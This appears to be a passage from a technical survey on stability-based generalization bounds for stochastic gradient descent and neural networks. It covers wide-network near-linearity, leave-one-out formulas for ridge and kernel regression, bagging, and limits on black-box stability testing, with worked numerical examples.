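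Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, compared two runs of stochastic gradient descent, one on a sample S and one on S⁽ⁱ⁾, which differs from S only in its i-th example. Both runs start from the same weights and use the same sequence of sample positions. Let Dₜ be the distance between their weights after t steps.

Suppose that the loss is Lipschitz in the weights with constant G, so that no gradient is longer than G. Suppose also that it is smooth with constant s, which means that its curvature in any direction lies between −s and s. If the loss is convex, the curvature is never negative. A step of size αₜ then has one of two effects:

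1. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs draw the same example. In a direction with curvature k, the step multiplies the distance between the runs by 1 − αₜk. This factor lies between −1 and 1 if αₜ ≤ 2/s, so the distance does not grow.
2. With probability 1/n, the runs draw the example that differs. Each moves by at most αₜG, so the distance grows by at most 2αₜG.

On average, therefore, E[Dₜ₊₁] ≤ E[Dₜ] + 2αₜG/n. The runs start together, and a distance D changes the loss at any test point by at most GD. After T steps,

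γ ≤ (2G²/n)(α₁ + … + α_T),

where γ now limits the change in loss averaged over the order of the examples. With G = 1, n = 50,000 and 50,000 steps of size 1/√n, the bound is 0.0089. Ten times as many steps would raise it to 0.089, so a run that ends sooner has a better guarantee.

### Losses that are not convex

If the curvature can be as low as −s, a step on a shared example can multiply the distance by 1 + αₜs. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) notes that the growth over a whole run can then reach about exp(s(α₁ + … + α_T)). With s = 1 and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, this is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. To keep the growth polynomial in T, the steps must shrink like 1/t.

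Suppose αₜ = c/t. The two runs are identical until they first draw the example that differs. By the union bound, this happens within the first t₀ steps with probability at most t₀/n, and in that case the losses still differ by at most M. Otherwise the distance starts to grow only after step t₀, and by step T it can have grown by a factor of at most about (T/t₀)^(sc). Together these give

γ ≤ Mt₀/n + (2G²/(s(n − 1)))·(T/t₀)^(sc).

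The best t₀ gives a bound of order T^(sc/(sc+1))/n. *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width* (Taheri and Thrampoulidis, 2024) states the result in this form.

The exponent is below 1, but only slightly if sc is large. Take M = G = c = 1, 50,000 examples and 100 passes through the data, or 5 million steps. The bound is 0.13 if s = 1 and 87 if s = 100. With s = 100, ignoring constants, it becomes vacuous after about 1.1 passes. Choosing c = 0.01 would reduce sc to 1, but the step sizes would add up to only about 0.15 over the 5 million steps, so the weights could hardly move.

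Such a schedule is also poor in practice. Ma and colleagues trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 with step sizes that shrank like 1/t and like 1/√t. The slower 1/√t decay led to faster training and better accuracy.

Whatever the schedule, γ equals M once a run is long enough to fit arbitrary labels, so a correct bound on γ can be informative only for shorter runs.

According to Ma and colleagues, researchers have relaxed the 1/t schedule in three ways. Some add random noise to every step, but these results are hard to extend to ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Some assume that the squared length of the gradient is at least proportional to the excess training loss, which rules out poor local minima. Others bound the difference between the training and population gradients instead of the losses, usually for a single pass through the data. Other work uses the width of the network.

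### Data, initialisation and order

A training run has up to three sources of randomness: the draw of the sample, the initial weights and the order of the examples. The bounds on γ above hold for every sample, but only on average over the order. The high-probability theorems for uniformly stable training therefore apply to the gap averaged over orders. A single run uses one order, and its gap may be larger than this average.

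A better bound holds for convex losses. If training makes shuffled passes through the sample, each pass uses the differing example exactly once. After E passes with step size α, the runs are at most 2αGE apart, whatever the order.

If training draws with replacement, a few orders draw the same example many times, which weakens the bound on γ. In 50,000 draws from 50,000 examples, a given example comes up ten or more times with probability about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. By the union bound, the probability that this happens to any example is at most 0.0056. So on at least 99.4% of orders, no example comes up more than nine times, and γ is at most 18αG².

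Much of the literature bounds only the expected gap. *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies training on several machines that each hold part of the data and repeatedly average their weights with those of their neighbours. The paper applies Markov's inequality to earlier results for convex losses to get a bound of order 1/(δ√N) for N examples in total, although this step strictly requires a gap that is never negative. It uses Fan and Lei's theorem on unequal sensitivities to prove its own bound, which is of order ln(1/δ)/√N, up to a factor of ln N. At δ = 0.001, this reduces the factor that depends on δ from 1,000 to about 7.

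The initial weights are independent of the sample, so a proof that holds for all initial weights can treat them as fixed. Proofs for wide networks often hold only for typical initial weights. The probability of drawing atypical ones is then added to the failure probability δ once, regardless of the number of examples.

### Why width helps

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m neurons,

f(w, x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼh(⟨wⱼ, x⟩),

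where wⱼ is the list of weights into neuron j, aⱼ is a fixed sign and h is a smooth function. Suppose that inputs have length at most 1 and that the first two derivatives of h are at most 1 in size. A change in one neuron's weights affects the output with a slope of at most 1/√m. If all m neurons change together, their slopes can add up to a total slope of 1, however wide the network is. The curvature can't build up in this way, because each neuron has its own weights, so it is at most 1/√m in every direction.

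If the weights move a distance of 1 from their initial values, the output can change by as much as 1, but it differs from a linear function of the weights by at most 1/(2√m), which is 0.005 for m = 10,000. A convex loss applied to a linear function is convex, so the loss of a wide network is almost convex in the weights near their initial values.

The loss has negative curvature of at most 1/√m times its slope with respect to the output. For the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yf)), this slope is at most 1, so a gradient step of size α multiplies the distance between two runs by at most 1 + α/√m. Over T steps the factor is at most exp(αT/√m), which stays moderate if m is of order T². Richards and Rabbat used this approach in 2021 and obtained a bound on the gap of order T/n.

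Taheri and Thrampoulidis noticed that the slope of the logistic loss is never larger than the loss itself. As training lowers the loss, the problem therefore becomes more nearly convex. They compare gradient descent on the whole sample with the hypothetical runs that leave out one example each, as in the proof for phase retrieval. If Dᵢ,ₜ is the distance from the run without example i after t steps, then

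Dᵢ,ₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + 2αFₜ/√m)·Dᵢ,ₜ + αℓᵢ,ₜ/n,

where Fₜ is the larger of the two runs' average losses on the shared examples and ℓᵢ,ₜ is the real run's loss on example i. The average loss falls roughly like 1/t, so its sum over all the steps grows only like a power of ln T. A width of order ln⁴T is enough to keep the total growth factor bounded. Averaging over i turns ℓᵢ,ₜ into the training loss, and the average distance is then of order 1/n, up to logarithms. The proof needs no union bound over the examples because it uses only this average.

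Taheri and Thrampoulidis prove that the training loss falls by assuming that, at initialisation, some direction in weight space increases y·f with a slope of at least ν, the margin, at every example. After about n steps, the expected loss on new data is then of order 1/n, up to logarithms. With the other constants set to 1, their theorem requires a width of at least 4,096(2 + ln T)⁴/ν⁴ and bounds the expected gap by 24(2 + ln T)²/(ν²n). The table gives the values for n = T = 50,000.

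| Margin ν | Required width | Bound on the expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the largest possible) | 110 million | 0.079 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 trillion | 7.9 |

A network that always outputs zero has a logistic loss of 0.69, so the bound is useless for the smaller margin. The margin can be small even on simple data. In one of the paper's examples, the label depends only on the first two of d coordinates and the rest are random signs. The margin is then of order 1/d with high probability over the initial weights, so the required width is of order d⁶ and the bound on the loss is of order d³/n. For d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, a useful bound needs 10¹² neurons and more than a million examples.

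The result requires a smooth h, which excludes the popular ReLU function, max(0, u). It also concerns only the expected loss over samples, and Taheri and Thrampoulidis left a high-probability version to future work.

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, extended the stability argument to three layers, again for smooth functions and on average over samples. For regression with squared loss, they proved an expected excess risk of order 1/√n, and of order 1/n if the best network has zero risk. For two-layer networks with the factor 1/√m whose best weights have length at most 1, the 1/√n rate requires a width of order n^(3/2), which is about 11 million for 50,000 examples. The theorem also allows much narrower networks with a smaller factor in front of the sum, but only if the best weights are so small that the best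 network's output is nearly constant.

### Deep networks and a union over all inputs

In June 2026 Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, proved high-probability bounds for ReLU networks of any depth, trained with squared loss. Instead of stability, they use the near-linearity of wide networks to show that four models are close to one another:

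1. the trained network;
2. its linear approximation around the initial weights;
3. gradient descent with the kernel that belongs to this linear approximation;
4. gradient descent with the limit of that kernel for an infinitely wide network.

Standard results bound the excess risk of the last of these. The network therefore reaches the same rate, n^(−2a/(2a+b)) up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible under their assumptions. Here a measures the smoothness of the true function, and b, which is between 0 and 1, measures the complexity of the kernel. With a = 1/2 and b = 1, the rate is 1/√n, and gradient descent needs only about √n steps.

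The required width is a polynomial in n, the input dimension d and the depth L, but the exponents are large. For a = 1/2, b = 1, n = 50,000, d = 784 (a 28 by 28 pixel image) and L = 3, the width is about 8 × 10⁴¹ neurons per layer if every hidden constant is 1.

One reason for requiring a large width is a union bound. To compare the kernel of the random initial network with its limit, Zhou and colleagues need an event over the initial weights whose failure probability is at most δ plus

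L·exp(O(dL ln m) − Ω(m^(1/3))),

where O(…) and Ω(…) hide constant factors. For a fixed pair of inputs, a wide random network has a kernel close to the limit with very high probability. An average of m independent bounded quantities, for example, misses its mean by m^(−1/3) or more with probability of order exp(−m^(1/3)) or less. But the bound on the risk concerns new inputs, so the kernel has to be accurate at every possible input, and there are infinitely many.

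However, for given initial weights, a ReLU network divides its inputs into finitely many groups according to which neurons are active. Zhou and colleagues use the fact that there are at most m^(dL) = exp(dL ln m) such patterns. The formula thus has the form of a union bound over L layers and m^(dL) combinations of active weights, each of which fails with probability at most about exp(−m^(1/3)). A larger width m increases the number of patterns, but it reduces the probability of each failure so quickly that the product eventually becomes tiny.

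The required width depends on the hidden constants, which we again assume to be 1. With d = 784 and L = 3, the exponent is 2,352 ln m − m^(1/3), which becomes negative only when m exceeds about 5 × 10¹⁴. The bound on the failure probability falls abruptly near this width. It is above 10¹⁰⁵ for a network 1% narrower, and increasing the width by less than 0.03% lowers it from 3 to below 0.01. If the first hidden constant were ten times larger or smaller than the second, the threshold would change by a factor of about 2,000.

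The proof needs nearly all of this width to cover inputs outside the sample. Under the same assumptions, a union bound over the 2.5 billion pairs of 50,000 training inputs would need only about 20,000 neurons per layer for a failure probability of 0.01. Earlier work on classification by deep networks covered only the training inputs, but Zhou and colleagues could not do the same because they needed the approximation to hold at new inputs too.

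### Minimum-norm networks

Outside the near-linear regime, two runs may end with very different weights even if they make the same predictions, for instance because the neurons of a hidden layer are in a different order. El Harzli, Nam and colleagues therefore compare predictions instead of weights in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026). They study the network with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that output every training label (1 or −1) exactly. Such a network can't be uniformly stable, so they count it as stable if replacing a training example changes the output at a new input by at most ε, except with probability p.

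They assume that the first few layers already compute something stable. More precisely, a weighted sum t(x) of the outputs of an early layer must satisfy this condition. They also assume that the next weight matrix has nearly rank one, so that the later layers learn almost nothing about x except t(x). We can see why this helps if the rank is exactly one:

1. The layers have ReLU neurons and no constant offsets, so the final output is proportional to t where t is positive. Where t is negative it is also proportional to t, possibly with a different factor.
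2. The network outputs 1 or −1 at every training example, so the training examples determine both factors.
3. The networks before and after the replacement share n − 1 training examples. If t hardly changes, neither do the factors, and the final outputs are nearly the same.

This works only if t isn't too close to zero at the training examples. Minimising the norm ensures that, because a tiny t would require large weights in later layers.

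El Harzli and colleagues also constructed a case in which the early layers are stable but the next matrix does not have low rank. Replacing one example then usually changes the output by more than a fixed amount, so stable early layers do not guarantee a stable output.

If the next matrix has rank exactly one and is in layer k of L, the whole network satisfies the condition with ε multiplied by a constant times (1 + B^(2L−k+1)). Here B is an upper bound on the norm of each weight matrix in some network that fits the data. With B = 2, L = 10, k = 2 and a constant of 1, the factor is about 524,000. If ε = 1/√n, the bound on the change in output is below 1 only when n is more than 270 billion examples.

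The assumptions are also hard to verify for networks used in practice. El Harzli and colleagues cite evidence that training tends to produce low-rank matrices, but they do not prove that the early layers are stable. They also assume that training finds the exact minimum. In theory, gradient descent tends towards solutions of this general kind, but Taheri and Thrampoulidis note that such results become relevant only after exponentially many steps.

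Even if all the assumptions hold, the conclusion is weaker than a bound on the gap. The probability p applies to one position at a time and need not shrink as n grows. Stable predictions at new inputs also do not control the training error, as we saw with the learner that memorises its examples.

### Homogeneous networks

Ma and colleagues also study stochastic gradient descent, but track only the direction of the weights. They consider networks in which multiplying all the weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^H, for some fixed H. A ReLU network with H layers and no offsets has this property, and so does a deeper one if training normalises the weights in all but the last H layers. The sign of the output, and hence the predicted class, depends only on the direction of the weights.

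A step of size αₜ changes the direction of the weights about as much as a step of size αₜ‖wₜ‖^(H−2) would if the weights had length 1. In their main theorem, the loss is zero when the output has the correct sign and equals the output's absolute value when the sign is wrong, so training tends to shorten the weights. If H = 3 and the length decays as 1/√t, step sizes that decay only as 1/√t have the same effect on the direction as step sizes that decay as 1/t. The non-convex argument of Hardt, Recht and Singer then applies to the directions. In an experiment with a three-layer network, step sizes that decayed as 1/(t‖wₜ‖) gave about the same training accuracy as those that decayed as 1/√t, and both did better than those that decayed as 1/t.

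The resulting bound on the expected gap is of order T^(q/(q+1))/n, the same form as before with q in place of sc. For smooth losses, the bound shrinks with n as long as T grows more slowly than n^(1+1/q), so it allows several passes through the data. But q is at least four times the ratio of the largest possible loss to the lowest achievable population risk, both for weights of length 1. Ignoring constants, the limit for 50,000 examples would be about 15 passes even if this ratio were 1, and about 1.3 passes if it were 10.

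The theorem also requires the training loss to stay above half the lowest achievable population risk, which must be positive. Ma and colleagues show that this is necessary if labels are noisy, because a lower training loss implies a gap between training loss and population risk of at least half that lowest risk. The requirement excludes networks that fit every label, such as the one trained on random labels in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

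### Random networks that fit the data

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, replace training by a random draw. From all the settings of a ReLU network's weights that fit the training labels to within a small tolerance, they pick one uniformly at random. The network has D layers of W neurons. They assume that a much smaller network, with d layers of w neurons, already computes the right answers. Their proof compares volumes in the space of weights:

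1. Take any fixed setting of the weights that is wrong on more than a fraction r of new inputs. It fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − r)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−rn). On average, the bad settings that fit the sample therefore fill at most a fraction e^(−rn) of the space.
2. Copy the small network into the large one and keep the remaining neurons silent. The weights on the connections out of silent neurons can then take any value. Only about wWD weights have to lie in narrow ranges, so the settings that behave like the small network fill at least a fraction exp(−C·wWD·ln Q), where 1/Q is roughly the relative width of the ranges and C is a constant.
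3. If rn is much larger than C·wWD·ln Q, most of the settings that fit the sample must be good ones.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw of the weights, the random network is wrong on at most a fraction of order (wWD·ln Q + ln(1/δ))/n of new inputs. In general, ln Q is proportional to d up to logarithmic factors, so the first term in the numerator is proportional to wdWD, again up to logarithmic factors. For a large network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons and a small network with 3 layers of 10 neurons, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights.

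The ranges in the second step have a positive width only if slight changes in the small network's weights have little effect on its output. Madhow and Wang call this structured stability. It concerns changes in the weights, not the removal of a training example, so it is not leave-one-out stability.

Their proof does, however, handle rare bad samples with only a small increase in the bound. The small network may depend on the data, and it needs to exist only on good samples, which have total probability at least 1 − p. The bound then contains ln(1/(δ − p)) instead of ln(1/δ). With δ = 0.01 and p = 0.005, this term rises from 4.6 to 5.3. Kutin's inequality multiplies p by a factor of order n², but here p has no such factor, because the first step averages over all samples without conditioning on the sample being good.

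Noisy labels weaken the result considerably. If a fraction ν of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is at least of order Wν, where W is the number of neurons per layer. With 1,000 neurons per layer and 1% of the labels wrong, Wν is 10, but the fraction of wrong predictions cannot exceed 1. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that the random draw is unrealistic. They chose it to isolate the architecture's contribution from that of gradient descent.

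### Which results cover a single run

The table shows how each result treats the three kinds of chance.

| Result | Sample | Initial weights | Order of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt, Recht and Singer, expected gap | averaged | averaged | averaged |
| Wang, Lei and colleagues | averaged | any start with bounded loss | not random |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | averaged | any start that meets the conditions | not random |
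| Zhou and colleagues, gradient descent | high probability | high probability | not random |
| Zhou and colleagues, stochastic gradient descent | high probability | high probability | averaged |
| Ma and colleagues | averaged | averaged | averaged |
| El Harzli and colleagues | high probability, for one replacement and one new input | no training run | no training run |
| Madhow and Wang | high probability | random final weights, high probability | no training run |

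Of the results for gradient training in the table, only Zhou and colleagues' result for gradient descent holds with high probability over all the randomness in a single run, and it requires the enormous widths calculated above. The theorems that allow ordinary widths hold only on average over samples, assume that part of the network is stable, or replace training with a random draw.

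## Measuring stability on trained models

The results for neural networks in the previous section either assume some kind of stability or derive it under conditions that ordinary networks don't meet. An alternative is to measure stability by leaving out some examples, retraining the network and comparing the predictions.

No experiment can measure uniform stability, because it is a maximum over all samples and a finite number of training runs can't rule out a rare sample on which the loss changes by M. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, therefore call it unsuitable as a target for statistical inference. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* defines a weaker version that averages over samples but still takes the worst replacement and the worst test point. Experiments can more realistically measure the leave-one-out error on a given sample, the typical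 change at a new input, or the disagreement between two particular models.

Even the leave-one-out error normally takes n training runs. For one family of methods, a single run is enough.

### An exact formula for ridge regression

Ridge regression picks the weights w that minimise

Σⱼ (yⱼ − ⟨w, xⱼ⟩)² + λ‖w‖².

Let f be the resulting model and f⁻ⁱ the model trained without example i, with the same λ. Each prediction of f is a weighted sum of the n training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs and λ. The leverage hᵢ is the weight of yᵢ in the prediction at xᵢ, so raising yᵢ by 1 raises that prediction by hᵢ. The leave-one-out residual then follows in three steps:

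1. Change the label yᵢ to f⁻ⁱ(xᵢ) and train on all n examples. The result is f⁻ⁱ again, because f⁻ⁱ already minimises the objective on the other examples and makes no error on the altered one.
2. Only one label has changed, so the prediction at xᵢ moves by hᵢ times the change in that label: f⁻ⁱ(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) + hᵢ(f⁻ⁱ(xᵢ) − yᵢ).
3. Subtracting both sides from yᵢ and collecting terms gives

yᵢ − f⁻ⁱ(xᵢ) = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/(1 − hᵢ).

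The leave-one-out residual is thus the ordinary residual divided by one minus the leverage. For one dataset of three examples with a single feature, and with λ = 2, the best weight is Σxⱼyⱼ/(Σxⱼ² + λ) = 16/16 = 1, and the leverage of example i is xᵢ²/16.

| Input | Label | Prediction | Residual | Leverage | Leave-one-out residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.0625 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.25 | −1.33 |
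| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5625 | 2.29 |

Retraining without the third example confirms the last row. The weight becomes 4/7 and the prediction at 3 is 1.71, which misses the label by 2.29. The ordinary residuals all have size 1, so they don't show how much the fit depends on the third example. The mean squared error is 1 on the training sample and 2.71 when each example is predicted by a model trained without it.

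By the same argument, removing example i changes the prediction at any other input x by the example's leave-one-out residual times the weight of yᵢ in that prediction. At x = 4, the third label has weight 4 × 3/16 = 0.75, so removing the third example lowers the prediction by 1.71. For ridge regression we can compute the exact effect of every removal on every prediction, though only for the sample we have. The leverages add up to at most the number of features. With 10 features and 10,000 examples, their average is at most 0.001, and most removals hardly change the predictions.

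### From kernels to wide networks

The formula also works with infinitely many features, because it needs only the matrix K of kernel values k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The leverages are the diagonal entries of K(K + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Stone published the formula for a single output in 1974. *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi, 2022) derives a version for classification accuracy and another for λ = 0, the usual setting in deep learning.

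When λ = 0 and the model fits every label, each residual is 0 and each leverage is 1, so the formula becomes 0/0. For λ > 0, the residual and one minus the leverage both contain a factor λ, which cancels. As λ goes to zero, the leave-one-out residual tends to (K⁻¹y)ᵢ/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, where y is the list of labels. A model with zero training error can therefore have a large leave-one-out error, which we can compute without retraining.

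Bachmann and colleagues apply this to neural networks by using the near-linearity of very wide networks, described in the previous section. The features of the linear approximation are the slopes of the output with respect to each weight, and its kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. For an infinitely wide network, this kernel does not depend on the random initial weights and stays the same throughout training, so training with squared loss amounts to kernel regression with λ = 0.

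Bachmann and colleagues tested the formula with the kernel of a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With about 500 training examples or more, the leave-one-out loss and accuracy were close to the test values, and at 20,000 they were very close. They stayed close when the experimenters randomised a growing share of the training labels and measured errors against the true labels. Uniform stability is the same in all these cases, since γ = M for any procedure that fits every label.

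The leave-one-out error also rises sharply where the test error does. In models with a fixed set of random features, test error typically peaks when the number of features is about n, just enough to fit every label. With n − 1 features, the fit usually matches the labels in every direction of n-dimensional space except one, given by a unit vector v. Example i has residual vᵢ⟨v, y⟩, and one minus its leverage is vᵢ², so its leave-one-out residual is ⟨v, y⟩/vᵢ. Since v has length 1, most of its entries are of order 1/√n and a few are much smaller, which makes some leave-one-out residuals very large.

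The approximation requires squared loss, small learning rates and a network wide enough to stay nearly linear. The experiments on sample size and random labels used the infinitely wide limit, so they don't show how well the formula would describe an ordinary trained network. Such networks also learn their features from the training data, so removing an example and retraining would change the features. The formula holds them fixed and may therefore be too optimistic.

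This last problem disappears if the features come from other data. Bachmann and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and retrained only the top layer on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. For ResNet-18, the leave-one-out accuracy was 67.5% and the test accuracy was 67.2%. For DenseNet-161, the figures were 71.3% and 72.5%. These estimates have no stated failure probability. To turn them into a bound, we would still need a theorem from the earlier sections, and therefore some limit on the stability over other samples.

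### How much a model reveals about the missing example

A bound from 2022 replaces the change in predictions with a measure of information. Suppose we remove one of n examples at random, train on the rest, and show the model to someone who knows all n examples. If they can tell which example is missing, the model must treat the examples it has seen differently from the others. Rammal, Achille and colleagues, in *On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization*, measure this by the mutual information I between the model and the position of the missing example, given the n examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that the expected gap is at most

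(n/(n − 1))·E[√(I/2)].

Haghifam and others introduced the same measure independently that year. I is zero if the model does not depend on its data, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, if the missing example can be identified with certainty from the model. With 5,000 examples, this maximum gives a vacuous bound of about 2.1. Bounding the gap by 0.05 requires I to be about 0.005.

The weights of a deterministic network normally identify the missing example, because removing a different example gives slightly different weights. Rammal and colleagues therefore add random noise to the network's outputs. More noise lowers I but makes the predictions worse. They also measure the information in the predictions instead of the weights, which cannot increase I.

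A ResNet-18 fitted every training label when fine-tuned on each of two collections of a few thousand images. On MIT-67, which contains indoor scenes, the test error was 33.9% and the bound 49.3%. On Oxford Pets, the test error was 13.4% and the bound 51.4%. The bound was slightly higher on Oxford Pets even though the network made far fewer errors there, so it gives little indication of which task is easier. The version of the bound based on the weights was vacuous on both datasets.

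These figures have no confidence level because the theorem bounds the gap on average over samples, and it applies to the noisy version of the network. Rammal and colleagues also estimated the information from only ten removals, repeated with three random seeds, whereas the formula averages over all n. Their result supports the idea that predictions change little, but it does not give a guarantee for any particular network.

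### Removing blocks instead of single examples

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, derived a bound that certifies a particular network. They divided the training sample into J = 5 blocks. For each block, they trained a reduced network on the other four, with the same settings as the full network trained on all five. They also built a k-nearest-neighbour classifier from the reduced network's last hidden layer, which labels an image by majority vote among the k training images with the nearest representations in that layer.

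If the full network misclassifies an image, at least one of three things must have happened:

1. The nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong.
2. The reduced network disagrees with the nearest-neighbour classifier.
3. The full network disagrees with the reduced network.

The error rate of the full network is therefore at most the sum of the three probabilities. The first two can be estimated on the block that the reduced network was not trained on. The third, which measures stability, can be estimated from new inputs without labels. Göring and colleagues used the standard test images without their labels.

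Given the training data, the networks are fixed, so each of the three observed rates is an average of independent results. A sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper limit for each probability. With 10,000 images in a block, an observed rate of 5% gives a limit of about 6.4%. The union bound covers 70 limits on the held-out blocks (five blocks, seven values of k and two rates) and five limits on the disagreement between networks. Each group has a failure probability of 0.025, so the final bound holds with 95% confidence over the draw of the training sample and the unlabelled inputs.

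This union bound does not depend on the number of training examples. Using n blocks of one example each would be useless, mainly because each reduced network would have only one test example, though the union would also be larger. Even if a network passed its one test, the upper limit on its error rate would be above 0.9999999.

The table shows some of the results for networks trained from scratch.

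| Data | Network | Test error | Bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small vision transformer | 12.3% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small vision transformer | 37.1% | 99.3% |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so the last bound, 99.3%, is worse than the 99% error rate of random guessing. The disagreement between the full and reduced networks contributes 35.4 points of that bound, so losing a fifth of the data evidently changes many of the network's predictions. This is only weak evidence about its leave-one-out stability, because removing a block of 10,000 images is a much larger change than removing one.

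The certificate doesn't need the nearest-neighbour classifier. The reduced network's error rate on the held-out block is at most the sum of the first two observed rates, so testing that network directly would give a smaller bound. Göring and colleagues include the classifier to find out whether the network's representation keeps the classes apart.

### Stability by averaging

Instead of measuring the stability of a procedure, we can modify the procedure to make it stable. Bagging trains the same base method on many random subsets of the sample, called bags, and averages the predictions. (The confidence boosting described earlier also trains several models, but it selects one of them.) Suppose each bag contains m of the n examples, let p = m/n, and suppose that every prediction lies between 0 and 1. If we average over all possible bags, then for every sample and every fixed test input x

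(1/n) Σᵢ (f(x) − f⁻ⁱ(x))² ≤ p/(4(n − 1)(1 − p)),

where f is now the bagged model. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved the guarantee, and Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, state it in this form as a special case of a theory that covers other changes to the data. It assumes nothing else about the base method or the distribution.

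The reason is that the prediction from a random bag can't depend strongly on the presence of many different examples. Let T be that prediction at x, and let Bᵢ be 1 if the bag contains example i and 0 otherwise. The bagged prediction is the mean of T, and without example i it becomes the mean over the bags that don't contain it. The two differ by Cov(T, Bᵢ)/(1 − p). Because the indicators Bᵢ are nearly uncorrelated and T has variance at most 1/4, the squares of the n covariances add up to at most about p(1 − p)/4, however erratic the base method is.

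With n = 10,000 and bags of 5,000, the root mean square change in the prediction at x is at most 0.005. By Markov's inequality, at most about 1% of removals change the prediction by more than 0.05. Soloff and colleagues show that no such guarantee that holds for all base methods can be tighter by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee is much weaker if it has to cover every example. To exclude even one exception, the fraction of exceptions must be below 1/n, and the same calculation then allows a change of about 0.5. A better proof wouldn't remove this weakness, as an example from Soloff and colleagues shows. Their base method memorises its inputs, predicting 1 at any input in its bag and 0 elsewhere. Removing a training input x changes the bagged prediction at x from p, the probability that a bag contains x, to 0. Limiting every change to 0.01 for all base methods would require bags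 of only 100 examples.

The memorising method also shows why bagging controls the leave-one-out error better than the training error. If all training inputs are different, at most one example's removal changes the prediction at a fixed input. But the training error is measured at each example's own input, where removing that example always changes the prediction by p. Suppose every label is 1, the loss is the absolute error, and new inputs never repeat old ones. With p = 1/2, the bagged model has a training error of 0.5, while its risk and leave-one-out error are both 1.

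For a loss that changes no faster than the prediction, bagging thus limits the hypothesis stability βₕ, which controls how accurately the leave-one-out error estimates the risk. With M = 1, n = 10,000 and βₕ = 0.005, the earlier bound based on Chebyshev's inequality gives an error term of 0.55 at δ = 0.05. With a million examples it is 0.17. The bagging result holds for any base method with bounded predictions, but it applies to the averaged prediction. If we round that average to a class label, a tiny change near 1/2 can change the label.

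Bagging also takes a lot of computation. There are too many possible bags to average over them all, and using a random selection adds sampling error. In the example above, keeping the additional change below 0.05 for all but another 1% of cases takes about 4,800 models, each trained on 5,000 examples. Smaller bags improve stability but usually make the individual models less accurate. Barber and Samworth leave open how best to balance stability against closeness to the original method's predictions.

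### Why testing cannot certify a black box

Suppose we can't analyse a training procedure but can run it on any data, including invented data. We want to test whether it is stable, meaning that with probability at least 1 − η, leaving out one training example changes the prediction at a new input by at most β. A valid test has probability at most α of certifying an unstable procedure as stable, whatever the procedure and data distribution.

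Kim and Barber proved that such a test has little chance of certifying even a very stable procedure if data are limited. Let η* be the procedure's true probability of a change larger than β, and let N be the number of labelled examples available. If infinitely many labels are possible, as in regression, then

P[the test certifies the procedure] ≤ α·((1 − η*)/(1 − η))^(N/n).

With N = n, α = 0.05 and η = 0.01, a procedure that never changes its predictions is certified with probability at most 5.05%. A test that certified 5% of procedures at random would do almost as well.

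The proof constructs an unstable twin of the stable procedure:

1. Choose a label value that the test never tries in any of its training runs. The twin behaves exactly like the original unless its n training examples include that value, in which case its predictions shift.
2. Change the distribution so that each example has the special label with a small probability c. Choose c just large enough for the twin to fail the stability condition, which means that (1 − c)ⁿ(1 − η*) is just below 1 − η.
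3. With probability (1 − c)^N, none of the available examples has the special label, and the test can't distinguish the twin from the original. The test may certify the twin with probability at most α, so it can certify the original with probability at most α/(1 − c)^N, which gives the bound.

*Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extended this limit to classification and to limited computing power. Nearly the same limit holds when there are few classes but practically unlimited possible inputs, with unlabelled examples counting towards N. For limited computing power, another limit replaces N with the total number of training examples used in all the runs. With limited data, a test can do well only if there are few enough possible inputs and labels to try essentially all of both.

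More data helps. Kim and Barber describe a simple test that splits the data into independent samples of size n, trains on each with and without one example, and counts the large changes. Its power is close to the limit when data and computing are scarce relative to the number of possible inputs and labels. For η = 0.01 and α = 0.05, about 300 samples with no large changes are enough. But the union bound over 10,000 examples requires η = 10⁻⁶ for a total failure probability of 0.01, and certifying that would take about three million independent samples of 10,000 examples each.

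The other methods in this section avoid the limit. The ridge formula uses knowledge of how the procedure works, and bagging makes the procedure stable by construction. Göring and colleagues certify the disagreement between two finished networks, but this doesn't show what the procedure would do on another sample. Luo and Barber suggest studying procedures that are only partly a black box, such as a simple regression on complicated features.

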